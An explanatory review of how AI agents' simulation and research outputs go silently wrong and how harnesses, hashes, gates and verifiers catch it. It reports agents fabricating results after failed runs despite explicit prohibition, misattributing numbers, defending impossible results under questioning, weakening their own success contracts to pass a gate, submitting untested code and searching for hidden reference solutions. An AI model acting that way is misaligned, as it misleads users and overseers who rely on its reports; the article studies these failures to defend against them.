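Most of the checks that pass compare the solution with itself or with the wrong input. The text search is worse than no check, because it would reject the correct file, which does not contain 0.008. The three checks that fail all use the water's density or its ordinary viscosity, taken from outside the solver's files. They work only if whoever runs them handles the density correctly.

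The Reynolds number is perhaps the most useful of the three because using it requires no exact solution. A value of 6,700 is far too high for smooth flow, which contradicts the set-up's assumption that the channel needs no turbulence model.

### Benign, loud and silent errors

In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the researchers sorted agents' errors by their effect and by how easily someone could detect them. The simulations follow the movement of individual atoms in tiny time steps. If the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds (fs), an agent can get this wrong in three ways:

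- **Benign error:** a step of 1 fs. The run takes longer, but the physics stays valid.
- **Loud error:** a step of 10 fs. The simulation crashes.
- **Silent error:** a step of 3 fs. The run finishes with plausible output, but the thermodynamics is wrong.

The example shows that a larger mistake can be safer than a smaller one. A run that finishes with an obviously impossible result also counts as a loud error, so whether an error is loud depends partly on what the reader knows. A velocity of 1 m/s in the water channel is a loud error to a reader who expects millimetres per second.

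Park and colleagues ran their multi-agent system in full 30 times on one task, computing how fast lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors, four had silent errors, and none had loud errors. A single agent with the same tools and written procedures also did 30 runs, of which 17 passed, 12 had silent errors, and one had a loud error. Across both systems, the errors were silent in 16 of the 17 runs with serious errors. The researchers had not optimized the single agent, and both systems used GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken.

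In a command to measure how far the lithium ions had moved, the agent mistakenly chose an option that subtracts the average motion of the selected atoms instead of the motion of the whole system. The command accepts that option and produces a smooth curve. A basic version of the agent made this mistake in 99 of 100 scripts. Adding a second model to mark the relevant parts of the software manual raised the pass rate from 1% to 66%.

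The seriousness of an error can also depend on what the agent writes in its report. The written procedure required the agents to extend a simulation if a straight-line fit to the ions' motion fell below a set quality. In four of the multi-agent runs, the fit fell slightly short and the system did not extend the simulation. In three, it reported the result but warned that the fit was inadequate, and Park and colleagues classed the error as benign. In the fourth, it left out the warning, and they classed the error as silent.

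### A false summit in a graphene reactor

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows silent errors through a whole project, in which a researcher used the language models GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate a graphene-growth reactor in MOOSE, an open-source simulation package. The researcher had a background in electrical engineering but no training in fluid mechanics or heat transfer. In the reactor, methane flows at low pressure through a tube furnace at 1,273 K and deposits a single layer of carbon on copper foil.

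When the researcher asked for the complete model in one prompt, no attempt converged. These failures were at least loud. The researcher then built the model in six stages and fixed a numerical criterion before each one:

| Stage | Physics | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane transport | No change in methane without a reaction |
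| 3 | Gas flow | Centreline speed is twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Speed rises in line with the fall in density |
| 5 | Transport in gas of varying density | Mass error below 1%, and no change in methane without a reaction |
| 6 | Surface reaction | Coverage between 0 and 1, methane balance within 0.3%, and stage 5 result recovered with the reaction off |

Chiang and He use the term false summit for a simulation that converges and looks plausible but has the wrong physics. Both models produced one when they worked without guidance from the literature. The gas expands roughly fourfold when heated, so an equation for the methane fraction Y has to include the gas density ρ. For the transport of methane by the flow, the models used ∇·(**u**Y) instead of ∇·(ρ**u**Y), where **u** is the gas velocity and ∇· measures net outflow.

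If no reaction took place and Y were the same everywhere, the correct term would be zero, because conservation of mass requires ∇·(ρ**u**) = 0 in steady flow, and the methane would stay uniform. The incorrect term would equal Y∇·**u**. In the heated zone, ∇·**u** was about 100 per second, so the simulation treated the expansion of the gas as a loss of methane.

At first, the false loss of methane was less than 1% and occurred near the copper, where a real reaction would use up methane. An attempt to suppress it effectively removed transport by the flow, and methane then fell to about 27% of its inlet value across much of the reactor. Both patterns looked like chemistry to a newcomer. Running the model with the reaction switched off exposes the error, because any remaining loss of methane must be false. With the correct equation, the difference in methane between inlet and outlet in that test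 fell below 0.01%.

The second false summit appeared in the surface reaction, although the researcher had by then given Claude explicit directions drawn from published work. It lasted through three revisions of the model:

1. The model left out two effects: deposition slows as the copper fills up, and hydrogen removes carbon. The copper became fully covered, yet the methane showed no detectable change.
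2. The reaction boundary had no effect, the code used a fixed methane concentration instead of the local one, and some units were inconsistent.
3. An inverted formula for gas density sped up the reaction. Graphene covered 98.5% of the copper within half a second.

Each time, Claude defended the result by arguing that the reaction was slow compared with the movement of gas. When the researcher pressed it about the impossibly fast coverage, it gave longer and more detailed versions of the same argument. A slow reaction does leave the methane nearly uniform, but so does a reaction that isn't working at all. GPT gave the same explanation when a bug had reduced its reaction rate to almost zero.

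Chiang and He estimate that the final result was about 200 times faster than expected. The reaction rates they list for the corrected model imply a time constant of about 29 minutes, so the true factor may have been much larger. A person found the faults by auditing the equations, code and units. Dividing the number of available sites on the copper by the deposition rate gives the approximate time needed to cover it, and this simple estimate would have shown earlier that something was wrong.

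In the study's other main failure, which Chiang and He call silent drift, GPT set the inlet velocity to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s at stage 3. The error persisted through 13 more prompts until the researcher found it in stage 6. The correct value takes a few lines to calculate. The gas supply is 100.5 cm³ per minute at standard conditions, which expands to about 1,750 cm³ per second at the reactor's low pressure and 300 K. Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm² gives 345 cm/s, or 3.45 m/s.

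Fixing criteria in advance prevented the researcher from adjusting the standard to fit the result, but it didn't guarantee a good standard. The stage 3 criterion compared the centreline speed with the inlet speed, but that ratio is the same at any inlet speed, so it couldn't reveal a wrong one. The correct ratio also depends on the shape of the cross-section. It is 2 for a round pipe, which some early versions of the model assumed, but 1.5 for a flat cross-section like that of the final model or the water channel. The third faulty version of the reaction model kept coverage between 0 and 1 and balanced mass almost perfectly, but no criterion addressed how fast the coverage should grow.

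This is a case study of one reactor by one researcher, who also classified the failures, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often. The same caution applies to its finding that GPT tended to let wrong values through while Claude tended to defend wrong equations. Directions from the literature reduced the prompts for stage 6 from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude, but both kinds of failure persisted.

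### Results that no simulation produced

In the graphene project, the numbers were wrong, but a solver had computed them. In *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), some agents gave up on the computation and made up the output. The benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers by writing the code from scratch. Experts at Peking University first reproduced each paper, and a grading agent compared the agents' results with theirs. Each agent tried every task three times.

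The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall. It scored 92% for following instructions, which here meant producing all the required files with real content, and 78% for understanding the method. It scored only 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. No agent scored above 90% in every category, which was the threshold for a full reproduction.

Typically, an agent wrote plausible simulation code that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. The agent then fabricated results rather than finding the cause, filling the output files with hard-coded numbers or values from a simplified formula or fitted curve. In one task on quantum materials, the main stage of the calculation only repeated the warm-up stage, and the plotting scripts drew exponential curves with preset decay rates instead of the simulation's results. The files had the right format, but some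 of the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

The task instructions had explicitly forbidden fabrication. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from early instructions over a long run, but they didn't test that explanation. They report fabrication in "several tasks" and give no overall rate.

Honest mistakes often raised no errors either. One agent's scripts for an electromagnetics problem ran without an error but produced no output. In a task on laser pulses, a missing step in a Fourier transform moved the pulse out of the time window, so the computed intensity was almost zero throughout. Agents rarely traced such results back to their cause or tested their code on a simple case with a known answer.

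PRBench dates from March 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since. No later scores on its tasks seem to be available, but results on other benchmarks are mixed. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote correct code for all 50 physics simulation tasks. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, which tests whether agents can reproduce papers' results from the original code, now counts as solved. But scores remain low on open-ended work. The best agents in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, passed 19% of tasks.

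*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 56 research projects that physicists had already carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced numerical results that passed in 46% of runs, and 27% of runs also met the physicists' essential requirements for the research. These pass rates don't show whether current agents still invent data when a simulation fails.

Physicists also read the failed runs of GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models in the study. The most common problem, in 48% of those runs, was a lack of rigour rather than of physics knowledge. The agent had often checked its work with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the work itself.

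## Requiring evidence before a claim of success counts

Developers can guard against false claims of success by having the harness itself check for certain records and reject a claim if any are missing or wrong. The protection depends on which records the harness checks, because the agent writes some of them and can edit others.

### Who wrote the record

This table ranks five kinds of record by how independent they are of the agent, starting with the least independent.

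| Record | Who writes it | Who can change it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | The agent | The agent | What the agent claims | Whether any of it happened |
| Logs from the agent's scripts | Code that the agent wrote | The agent | That a script reached certain lines | Whether the stage behind each line worked |
| Solver's own logs and result fields | The solver | Usually the agent, since they sit in its working folder | What the solver computed, and for how long | Whether the files are still as the solver left them |
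| Harness's record of commands and output | The harness | Whoever runs the harness | Which commands ran, when, and what they printed | Whether the printed text came from a solver or an `echo` |
| Hashed or externally stored copies | The harness or a storage service | Nobody, without causing a mismatch | That a file has not changed since a known time | Whether the file was right at that time |

A more independent record can be less informative. The harness's record may show that a solver ran for three minutes, but only the result fields contain the speeds. The safest arrangement combines the two by having the harness hash the solver's files as soon as the solver stops. Changing even one digit in a file gives a different hash. The harness must store the hashes where the agent can't write, or the agent could edit a file and replace its hash. File dates are weaker evidence because one command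 can reset them.

Developers also have to keep reference solutions away from the agent. In preliminary runs, Hamdi and colleagues saw coding agents try to find the solutions outside their working folder, so they moved the agents into an isolated container.

It is also safer to check an agent's progress externally than to rely on its own report. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) made agents on tau2-bench's customer-service tasks end every message with one of four tags for the current stage. The researchers determined the true stage by replaying the conversation so far in a fresh copy of the environment. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag 91–99% of the time before they had changed anything and 87–89% of the time after the task was complete, but only 6–12% of the time in between. By contrast, if formatting errors are ignored, GPT-6 Astra was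 right at every check during the work but at only 48% of checks after completion, when it tended to report that work remained.

Wang and colleagues conclude that software should not decide whether to continue or stop based only on the model's report. In a simulation, the software can compare the final time in the solver log with the requested end time, or count the finished cases in a sweep.

### Tracing one number back to its inputs

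Suppose an agent runs icoFoam, an OpenFOAM solver that simulates how a flow changes over time, and reports a peak speed of 0.001 m/s in a water channel. If the harness hashed the input files when the solver started and the result fields when it stopped, an auditor can trace the reported speed back through those files.

| Step | What the auditor finds | Written at |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | "Peak speed 0.001 m/s (run 07)" | 14:09:20 |
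| 2. Result file | Largest value in `centreline.csv` is 0.000997 | 14:06:31 |
| 3. Solver's velocity field | Values for 60 s after the start, with the same maximum | 14:06:02 |
| 4. Solver log | Run began at 14:03:10, reached 60 s and ended normally | 14:06:02 |
| 5. Input files | Inlet pressure 0.000008, viscosity 0.000001 | 14:02:44 |
| 6. Harness record | icoFoam ran in folder `run07` from 14:03:10 to 14:06:02 with exit code 0, and all hashes match | 14:06:02 |

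The report must name the run so that the auditor knows which files to open. In step 2, the value rounds to the reported one, though it is 0.3% low because the water has not quite reached its final speed after 60 seconds. In step 3, the auditor should extract the maximum with a separate tool, since the agent's script wrote `centreline.csv` and may have filled in a default value after an error. In step 4, the program, start time and case folder in the OpenFOAM log's header should match the harness's record.

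The times should also run in order. If the pressure file were dated 14:07, someone would have changed it after the solver finished, and the result would come from an earlier version of the file. A log from 13:40 would suggest that the script had skipped the solver because an old log was still in the folder. The hashes show whether a file's contents have changed even when its date looks right.

This audit shows that the number came from a particular solver run with particular inputs. It would also pass if the inlet pressure were 0.008 and the report gave a peak speed of 1 m/s.

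Tests need the same kind of link to the version the agent submits. In 15 of the 249 failed finite-element runs that Hamdi and colleagues examined, the agent edited its code after testing it and submitted the new version unchecked. Fourteen of these runs used a simple gate that accepted a submission if the agent's latest execution had ended with exit code zero. The gate did not compare the submitted code with the code that had run, although a hash would have made this easy.

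### Real numbers from the wrong run

A number can exist in an agent's files and still be wrong in its report. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers that AI agents had written about open research problems in the computational and physical sciences. The papers came from a benchmark that had published each agent's entire working folder, so the researchers could look for the source of each number.

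Researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, quantity or run, and six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already approved, so 53 out of 211 is not an estimate of how often agents misreport.

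Some papers reported a standard deviation as an average error, or the baseline method's score as the new method's. Others reported the result of a single run as an average over three. One reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the annotators could find that value only in a line that listed a step's duration as 1.57 seconds. An agent running a mesh study could easily make the same kind of mistake by reporting the coarse mesh's drag as the fine mesh's.

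These errors differ from the invented data in PRBench, where agents filled in results after their simulations had failed. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so they don't show which problem is more common in general. A missing source doesn't prove that an agent invented a value, because the agent may have calculated the value without saving it.

Searching the files for the reported value rarely catches misattribution. In the two samples, such a search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. An agent's output contains so many numbers that 88% of the values the researchers deliberately altered also matched one.

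Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares words. It measures how far the words around a number in the paper overlap with the file name and labels of each matching value. It then repeats the search with ten decoys, made by slightly changing the number's last digits. The checker certifies a number only if the overlap is high enough and no decoy scores as high. For example, it certified a paper's entropy of 0.8749, which matched the value 0.87487 under the label `half_chain_entropy_bits`. An error of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the closest in wording was a training setting, so the checker did not certify it.

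Annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications. But the checker certified only about a quarter of the results, and most of the rest did have a proper source. A person should therefore check uncertified results instead of assuming they are errors. Claude Opus 5.5, given the three best matches for each number, recognised nearly all of the properly sourced results, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker.

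Preventing the problem is probably easier than detecting it. The researchers suggest inserting numbers into a report directly from the result files, under descriptive labels, so that the agent never retypes them. For the water channel, a label could include the run, mesh, quantity and unit, as in `run07_mesh20_peak_speed_m_per_s`.

### EviBound's two gates

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a harness with one gate before a job and another after it. The harness uses MLflow, an open-source tool that gives each computing run an identifier and stores its status, measurements and files.

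The first gate checks what the agent promises to produce:

1. The agent proposes a contract that lists a run identifier, the required files, the required measurements and the final status "FINISHED".
2. The gate rejects the contract if a field is missing, a measurement has no type or range, the file list is empty, or an entry is a placeholder such as "TBD".
3. Three reviewing agents must all approve the contract, each with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.
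4. A rejected contract goes back for correction, at most twice.

After the job has run, the second gate checks what exists:

1. Look up the run identifier in MLflow, and fail the claim if the run is missing or MLflow does not respond.
2. Fail it if the run's status is not "FINISHED".
3. Fail it if any required file is missing.
4. If the contract sets ranges for measurements, fail the claim if one is missing or out of range.
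5. Otherwise, pass the result on to the report. A failed claim goes back to the stage that caused the problem, again at most twice.

Chen tested the system on eight short machine-learning jobs. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight, but none had the required evidence. With only the second gate, two of the eight failed verification. With both gates, seven passed and the first gate blocked the eighth. The jobs took 26 minutes in total, compared with 24 without gates.

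The results don't support Chen's description of this as a fall in false claims from 100% to 25% to 0%. Logging to MLflow was optional in the version without gates, so a missing record doesn't show that the work wasn't done. The two failures in the second version were claims that the gate rejected, so they never reached a report. Chen also gives the number of jobs verified in that version as five in one place and six in another.

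The first gate was mainly useful for catching bad contracts before the agent spent time on them. It also blocked a job because the contract contained a placeholder, though the same job had passed without the gate.

One of the corrections shows a weakness in the design. The agent had promised eight measurements, but its code produced only five. After the gate rejected the contract, the agent passed by promising only five. EviBound also sends a result that falls outside its permitted range back to the contract stage. If the agent can widen the range after seeing the result, passing the gate is weak evidence of success. Whoever assigns the task should set the requirements before the run, and the agent shouldn't be able to relax them.

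The evidence is also limited, because one author ran each job once with a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. The gate mostly tests whether files exist, and its ranges can be loose. Chen's example contract accepts any validation loss (a measure of a trained model's error) between 0 and 5. An equally loose contract for the water channel might allow any speed between 0 and 5 m/s, and so accept the result that is a thousand times too large. MLflow also stores whatever the agent's code sends it, so a script could log a speed of 0.001 m/s without starting a solver.

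A gate like this still detects when a run never happened, never finished or left no output, and it adds almost no overhead. But wrong results can pass it. The exit-code gate used by Hamdi and colleagues, for example, accepted 501 submissions, and 146 of them (29%) were wrong.

### Making the agent measure its final result

A gate can also require the agent to look at evidence before it claims success. Rodrigues and colleagues tested this in computer-aided design, where software can measure a finished part exactly. Four models wrote code for 13 mechanical parts, including flanges, washers and brackets. Each model tried every part three times, for a total of 156 attempts per condition.

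In the main condition, the harness built each version of the part and returned its measurements, such as its overall size, its volume, and the radius, position and length of each hole. It never gave the agent the required values or indicated whether the part had passed. If the agent changed its code and declared the part done in the same message, the harness did not accept the claim until the agent had received measurements of the new version.

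| Condition | Claims that were correct | Silent failures | Correct parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 64% | 22 (14.1%) | 64% |
| Measurements, but the agent could claim without seeing the final ones | 68% | 14 (9.0%) | 64% |
| Measurements of the final part required before a claim | 96% | 5 (3.2%) | 78% |
| Separate checker built on the same model | 96% | 4 (2.6%) | 62% |

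A silent failure here is a valid solid that breaks at least one requirement but that the agent reported as done. The first column also counts false claims about parts that never formed a valid solid.

The second and third conditions gave the agent the same measurements and differed only in the rule about claims, so the rule seems to matter more than the feedback. The evidence is strong for the accuracy of claims, which rose from 68% to 96% with the rule. It is weaker for silent failures alone, which fell from 14 to 5. That drop could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and one of the four models did slightly worse under the rule. Also, two models' runs without the rule took place three months after their runs with it.

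The second condition was originally a mistake in the researchers' first harness, which let agents claim success for code they had never measured. The researchers found the loophole in a mid-study audit.

An agent may not act on a measurement even after seeing it. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing whose bore stopped at 15 mm instead of running the full 30 mm length. The measurements showed this, and the agent mentioned it in its final message, but it still declared the part done.

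The audit also found that the grader had been too lenient. For instance, it had passed a plate whose holes were 5 mm deep when they should have gone through all 8 mm, because it checked each hole's radius but not its length. The researchers added checks on hole length, hole position, centre of mass and volume, then regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. These changes exposed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection, all of which the original grader had missed.

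A stricter grader can also fail good parts. A mechanical engineer on the research team judged 81 parts without seeing the grader's verdicts and agreed with 83% of them. Ten of the 14 disagreements came from one bracket whose description allowed two readings. On the other tasks, the engineer disagreed with four of 62 verdicts, each time passing a part the grader had failed. Halving every tolerance changed no verdicts, which suggests that most failures were large errors such as a missing feature.

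Requiring measurements raised the average input to the model from 211 to 2,821 tokens per attempt and roughly doubled its output, but this is still little computation compared with most simulations. A simulation harness could apply the same rule by extracting the flow rate, Reynolds number and wall forces from the final result and showing them to the agent before accepting its claim of success. The agent would have a harder task than in the design study, where the part's description stated the dimensions, because nobody knows the right drag coefficient in advance.

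### Gates reject good work too

A gate that relies on a model's judgement accepts some failed work and rejects some successful work. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, added a verifier to tau2-bench's retail tasks. When the agent finished, the same model read up to eight of the last messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decided whether the task was complete. It could not see the database the agent had been changing.

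The verifier rejected 83 of 137 invalid results (61%) and 16 of 92 valid ones (17%), for less than one cent per run. Because the agent was wrong so often, 54 of the 130 results the verifier accepted (42%) were still invalid, compared with 60% of all results before the check. In a smaller test on airline tasks, the verifier again rejected 61% of invalid results, but it also rejected 7 of the 17 valid ones (41%).

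With a better agent, a larger share of the verifier's rejections would be mistakes. Suppose an agent is right in 900 of 1,000 runs and the verifier makes errors at the same rates as in the retail tasks. The verifier would reject about 61 wrong runs and 157 right ones. The share of wrong results would fall from 10% of all runs to 5% of accepted runs.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Rejecting a correct two-minute simulation wastes little time, but rejecting one that took a week on a computing cluster means another week of computing if the only response is to run it again. Zhang and colleagues find that the verifier is most valuable when accepting a wrong result has severe consequences. Ordinary programs can also reject good runs, as the log reader did when it missed indented time lines, but developers can find and fix the faulty rule.

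### Reviewers built on the same model

In many agent systems, one copy of a model writes the simulation and another copy reviews it. The study of model judges described earlier found that models often accept false claims of success. A reviewer built on the same model may also share the misunderstanding that caused an error in the simulation.

In *Collaboration Dynamics and Reliability Challenges of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Tian and Zhang (2024) ran 1,120 trials of multi-agent teams on four finite-element problems about a flat elastic plate. A coder wrote the program, an executor ran it, and a critic reviewed it. Some teams also had a "rebuttal" agent told to think differently from the critic. All the language-model roles used GPT-3.5-Turbo.

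The rebuttal agent mostly agreed with the critic, endorsing its view in 39 of 43 replies on the first problem. In the failed trials, the critic made 16 reports of errors that did not exist, and the rebuttal agent endorsed 14 of them. It was more useful when it could react to something other than the critic's opinion. On the second problem, one team's rebuttal agent made five substantive suggestions, all after the executor had reported an error. That team had the highest success rate, at 25%.

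Adding a second, identical critic didn't help. Teams with a coder, an executor and one critic solved the second problem in six of 40 trials, and teams with two critics solved it in four. Tian and Zhang argue that the extra critic hurt performance by leading teams to agree early, but a difference of two trials is too small to show that.

No team caught the most serious error. On the two hardest problems, only four trials produced plots that looked right, and their programs used the wrong law relating stress to strain. The program that the researchers show used

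σ = 2Eν/(1 − ν²)·ε + E/(1 + ν)·tr(ε)·I

instead of

σ = E/(1 − ν²)·[(1 − ν)·ε + ν·tr(ε)·I].

Here σ is the stress, ε the strain and E the material's stiffness. Poisson's ratio, ν, describes how much the material narrows when stretched, tr(ε) is the sum of the stretches in the two directions, and I is the identity matrix. With ν = 0.3, as in these problems, the wrong law gives a shear stress 14% too low for the same strain, yet a plot of that stress can look normal.

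GPT-3.5-Turbo is far behind current models, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a newer reviewer would fail. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used newer models to look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the stronger of the outside models, and a weaker outside model did no better than the original one. The gain may therefore come as much from using a more capable reviewer as from using a different one.

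The reviewer's access and authority also matter. After studying agents' faulty self-checks, Hamdi and colleagues paired a coder with a tester from another developer. The tester wrote its tests from the task description and could run the coder's program but not read its source, so it could not simply follow the coder's reasoning. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only the tester could approve a submission.

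In one task on a material that undergoes large elastic deformations, the coder, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a program that matched an exact solution to about eleven decimal places. The tester, GPT-6 Astra, then moved every point on the boundary by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with the boundary, but one did not. The coder traced the fault to a wrong derivative, and the corrected program passed the independent evaluation.

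When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, six of 85 approved submissions were still wrong. With the roles reversed, ten were wrong. The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 89% for the first pairing, compared with 69% and 79% for the two models working alone. But the models working alone had to answer in one go, without running any code, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a second model.

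## Checking that the simulation encodes the requested problem

Tracing a reported number back to a particular solver run doesn't show whether that run solved the requested problem. Convergence doesn't show this either, because the solver never compares the equations in its input with the user's request.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) describes five deliberately faulty simulations of a substance diffusing through a plate with a hole in it. Each had one mistake: an absorbing hole wall instead of a sealed one, a missing source, a uniform diffusivity instead of a varying one, a steady calculation instead of a time-dependent one, or the wrong starting concentration. All five converged and gave plausible results. The researchers then built a program, called a verifier, that finds such mistakes by reading the input file, without running a solver or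 consulting a language model.

### How an input file states its equations

The verifier reads input files for MOOSE, the package used in the graphene project. MOOSE solves equations in their weak form, which means that it multiplies an equation by a test function ψ, integrates over the region, and requires the total to be zero for every test function. For steady diffusion of a substance with concentration c and diffusivity D, the equation is −∇·(D∇c) = 0. Multiplying by ψ and integrating by parts gives

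∫ ∇ψ·(D∇c) dV − ∫ ψ D(∂c/∂n) dS = 0.

The first integral covers the region and the second covers its boundary, where ∂c/∂n is the rate at which c changes in the outward direction.

Objects in the input file supply these terms. MOOSE's *Kernels System* describes a kernel as "a piece of physics" that represents one or more terms of the weak form, and the solver adds the terms. A `Diffusion` kernel supplies the first integral with D = 1, and a `TimeDerivative` kernel makes the problem time-dependent. According to MOOSE's *BCs System*, a Dirichlet condition sets the value of a variable on a boundary, and a Neumann condition sets a flux, which supplies the second integral. A list of the active objects is therefore a list of the terms in the equations.

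The verifier looks up each object in a table and rebuilds the encoded problem as a "physics contract", which has six parts:

- the terms of the equations, each with its variable, type, coefficient and location
- the boundary conditions
- the initial conditions
- whether the problem is steady or time-dependent
- the size of the region and the start and end times
- anything in the file that the verifier could not interpret

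It then compares this contract with a second one that states what the user wanted. For MooseBench, the researchers' benchmark of 220 simulation requests, the second contract comes from an expert-written input file.

### A membrane with one wrong boundary condition

One of the simplest MooseBench requests describes a membrane with a dissolved substance at concentration 1 on the bottom side and 0 on the top side. It asks for the steady concentration in between, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. An input with one mistake might contain these blocks:

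```
[Kernels]
  [diffusion]
    type = Diffusion
    variable = c
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [bottom]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = c
    boundary = bottom
    value = 1
  []
  [top]
    type = NeumannBC        # should be DirichletBC
    variable = c
    boundary = top
    value = 0
  []
[]
[Executioner]
  type = Steady
[]
```

The top boundary should hold the concentration at zero. `NeumannBC` holds the flux at zero instead, which seals the top of the membrane, so the concentration is 1 everywhere. The solver still converges, the concentration stays between 0 and 1, and inflow equals outflow because both are zero. A text search also finds both requested values, 1 and 0.

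Before comparing the contracts, the verifier puts them into a standard form so that different ways of writing the same problem match. It adds together constant diffusion terms that act on the same variable in the same place, and drops zero-flux conditions from simple diffusion equations because stating them has no effect. MFEM's *Boundary Conditions*, a guide to another finite element library, explains that leaving out a boundary integral sets it to zero, which imposes a "natural" condition of no flux.

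The verifier then matches variables by name, or by the terms that act on them if the names differ. It pairs up terms of the same type and conditions on the same boundary, and compares their details. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million. For the membrane, these rules give:

| Item | Requested | Found in the file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | Diffusion, coefficient 1 | Diffusion, coefficient 1 | Satisfied |
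| Bottom | Concentration 1 | Concentration 1 | Satisfied |
| Top | Concentration 0 | No condition, so no flux | Violated |
| Time | Steady | Steady | Satisfied |

Deleting the top boundary object would give the same result, since the file would still describe a sealed membrane.

The verifier can't resolve some checks. The file may use an object that is missing from the table, take a coefficient from a tabulated function, or contain a formula written differently from the reference. A report on one input by GPT-5.4 listed a diffusion coefficient of 1 as a violation because the contract required 30. It listed a heat-loss condition separately as unverified because the table did not include that type of boundary object.

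A check that the verifier cannot resolve must not count as a pass, because it provides no evidence that the input is right. If it did count, an agent could get a mistake past the verifier by writing it with an object the verifier cannot interpret. It must not count as a violation either, since the item may be correct and a model told to fix it might break it. An input passes only if every check is satisfied and the verifier has interpreted the whole file.

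The researchers also calculate an Intent Fidelity Score, the weighted share of checks that are satisfied. With their weights, the faulty membrane simulation would score roughly 0.85 out of 1, even though its answer is useless. The score helps compare models, but an input with a high score can still be unacceptable.

### Testing the verifier

Song and colleagues tested the verifier by changing the expert inputs in known ways. They made 962 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable, reordering blocks or splitting one term into two. The verifier accepted all of them, while a simpler comparison of objects and parameter values flagged 742 of them.

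They also made 1,313 harmful changes, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or changing the type of a boundary condition. The verifier flagged 1,286 of these and accepted none. Of the other 27, nine were unresolved, and for 18 the verifier could not rebuild any equation. All 27 would have passed if the verifier had accepted whatever it could not judge.

The researchers then ran a sample of the changed inputs in MOOSE. All 77 harmless rewrites left the solution unchanged, and 75 of the 80 harmful changes they could compare altered it.

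These conditions were favourable because each harmful change was a single known fault in a file made almost entirely of objects that the table covers. The same program rebuilds both contracts, so a mistake in its table could affect both and go unnoticed. The runs in MOOSE reduce that risk but cover only a sample.

A language model could make the comparison instead. *MOOSEnger* (2026) uses one to judge whether a MOOSE input matches the request, and separately tests the solver's error. Eight of ten inputs passed both tests, and the other two failed to run. In *Reliability by Architecture*, a model reviewed inputs for simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. It found all 12 planted contradictions with the request, but approved only one of 12 correct inputs and sent the other 11 to a person. The researchers left the reviewing model out of their main system.

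### How often a runnable input is wrong

Song and colleagues had three models each write one input file per MooseBench request, without feedback. They later tested newer models, which first wrote down their understanding of the request as a contract.

| Model | Runnable, of 220 | All satisfied | Only unresolved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) |
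| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) |
| GPT-6 Luna, contract first | 110 | 29 | 8 | 73 (66%) |
| GPT-6 Sol, contract first | 143 | 37 | 9 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, contract first | 133 | 75 | 18 | 40 (30%) |

The percentages are shares of runnable inputs. This is a lenient test, since an input counted as runnable if it started to solve or produced no error for two seconds. But among the first three models' inputs that ran to completion, a similar share (39–56%) violated the reference.

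Many of the mistakes were ordinary. Of the 180 violating inputs from the first three models, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition, while only 30 had a missing, extra or otherwise wrong term. Some inputs had more than one kind of mistake.

A violation doesn't always change the answer, so the researchers also solved the first three models' inputs for 98 of the requests. Of the 294 runs, 120 finished and could be compared with the reference solution. The error exceeded 1% for 56 of the 63 inputs with violations, compared with 6 of the 48 that satisfied every check. The median error was 193% for the inputs with violations and about 0.004% for those that satisfied every check.

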